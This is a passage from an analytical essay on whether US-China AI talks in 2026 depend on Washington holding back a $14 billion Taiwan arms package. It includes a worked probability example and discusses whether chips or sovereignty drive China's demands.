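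The delay did not stop all American military support for Taiwan. Taiwan received its first two long-delayed F-16V fighters in October and three more in early November, just before the Shenzhen summit. Over the summer, the unofficial American embassy in Taipei published a photograph of joint patrols by the US and Taiwanese coast guards, which Washington usually keeps quiet about. None of this visibly disturbed the AI talks. The fighter deliveries were less provocative than a new sale of the same size would have been, because China had objected to the sale years before. Still, they show that Beijing did not demand a complete halt to military support.

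Restraint on Taiwan may have helped the AI talks, but that was probably not its purpose. The summits also covered tariffs, Chinese purchases of American farm products and Iran, and wanting to extend the trade truce would have been reason enough for Trump to postpone a sale that would anger Beijing. In that case, the AI talks would be vulnerable, because Trump might approve the sale after getting the trade deal he wanted and disrupt them without intending to.

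All three 2026 summits took place with the arms package on hold, so they cannot show what China would do if Washington approved it. The outcomes are consistent both with AI talks being separable from the Taiwan question and with the talks depending on US restraint over arms sales. The Lima meeting is more informative because it followed an actual sale, but that sale was a seventh the size of the package, and the Lima statement created nothing that China could later suspend.

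In December 2025, the United States approved $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan. China responded with sanctions on American defence companies, but five months later it hosted Trump and announced an AI dialogue. Sales of that size evidently did not rule out AI talks for long. This case is also only a partial test, because Beijing had no AI dialogue to break off in December 2025 and both governments had five months to repair the damage.

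### What approval would show

Approval of the $14 billion package would be the first real test of whether the AI talks depend on American restraint over Taiwan. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the talks depend on restraint and that they are separable from Taiwan. In this hypothetical example, the observer gives the talks an 80% chance of continuing after approval if they are separable and a 30% chance if they depend on restraint. If the talks continued, the observer's probability that they are separable would rise from 50% to about 73%, and if they stopped, it would fall to about 22%.

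| After approval | Probability that the talks are separable |
|---|---|
| No approval yet | 50% |
| The dialogue continues | 73% |
| China suspends it | 22% |

The 73% is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), and the 22% is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7). Either result would change the observer's estimate considerably, while another friendly summit with the package still on hold would barely change it.

China's response to an arms sale might be hard to interpret. China could leave the AI dialogue formally in place but never agree on a date for the next session. It might also suspend trade talks and military contacts at the same time, in which case observers would learn little about its approach to AI in particular. Closing the incident channel would be a strong sign that Beijing was willing to use AI safety as leverage, because the channel is useful to both countries and takes little to maintain. Refusing to schedule a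 meeting of the dialogue would be a much weaker sign.

The presidents are next expected to meet at the G20 summit, which the United States hosts in December 2026. If Trump approved the package soon after that, it would suggest he had delayed it to protect the summits. If he cancelled it and China then accepted something substantial on AI, such as sharing detailed test results, it would be reasonable to infer that the two governments had made a trade, even if neither admitted it. A long further delay would be ambiguous, because weapons shortages could also explain it.

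### Whether chips or sovereignty drove China's demands

In these meetings, Xi asked Washington to limit arms sales to Taiwan and to oppose Taiwanese independence, and none of his known requests about Taiwan concerned chips. The two demands are decades older than the AI boom, and CSIS found no great change in the language in 2026.

Chinese officials complain about chips, as they did in Geneva in 2024, but they treat the issue as a trade and technology dispute with Washington. In September 2026 Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other", which is most naturally read as a complaint about export controls. The foreign ministry's summary includes this remark in its passage on AI, which is separate from its passage on Taiwan.

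Xi repeated his usual warning about Taiwan and called for cooperation on AI in Shenzhen on the day that Washington restricted Chinese orders to TSMC's factories, but the published accounts do not show him mentioning the factories. If access to TSMC were behind China's position on Taiwan, he might have been expected to mention them. This is only rough evidence, because Chinese officials might think about the factories more than they mention them in public. But the wording, age and timing of China's demands all suggest that its position is about sovereignty.

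Chips may have had more influence on the American side. Because US technology companies depend on Taiwan, a president has a reason to hold back an arms package to avoid provoking a crisis there, but also a reason to send it to deter China from starting a war. Trump has not publicly explained the delay in either of these ways. He has described the package as something to bargain with, and the published results of the three summits do not show what, if anything, he has received for it.
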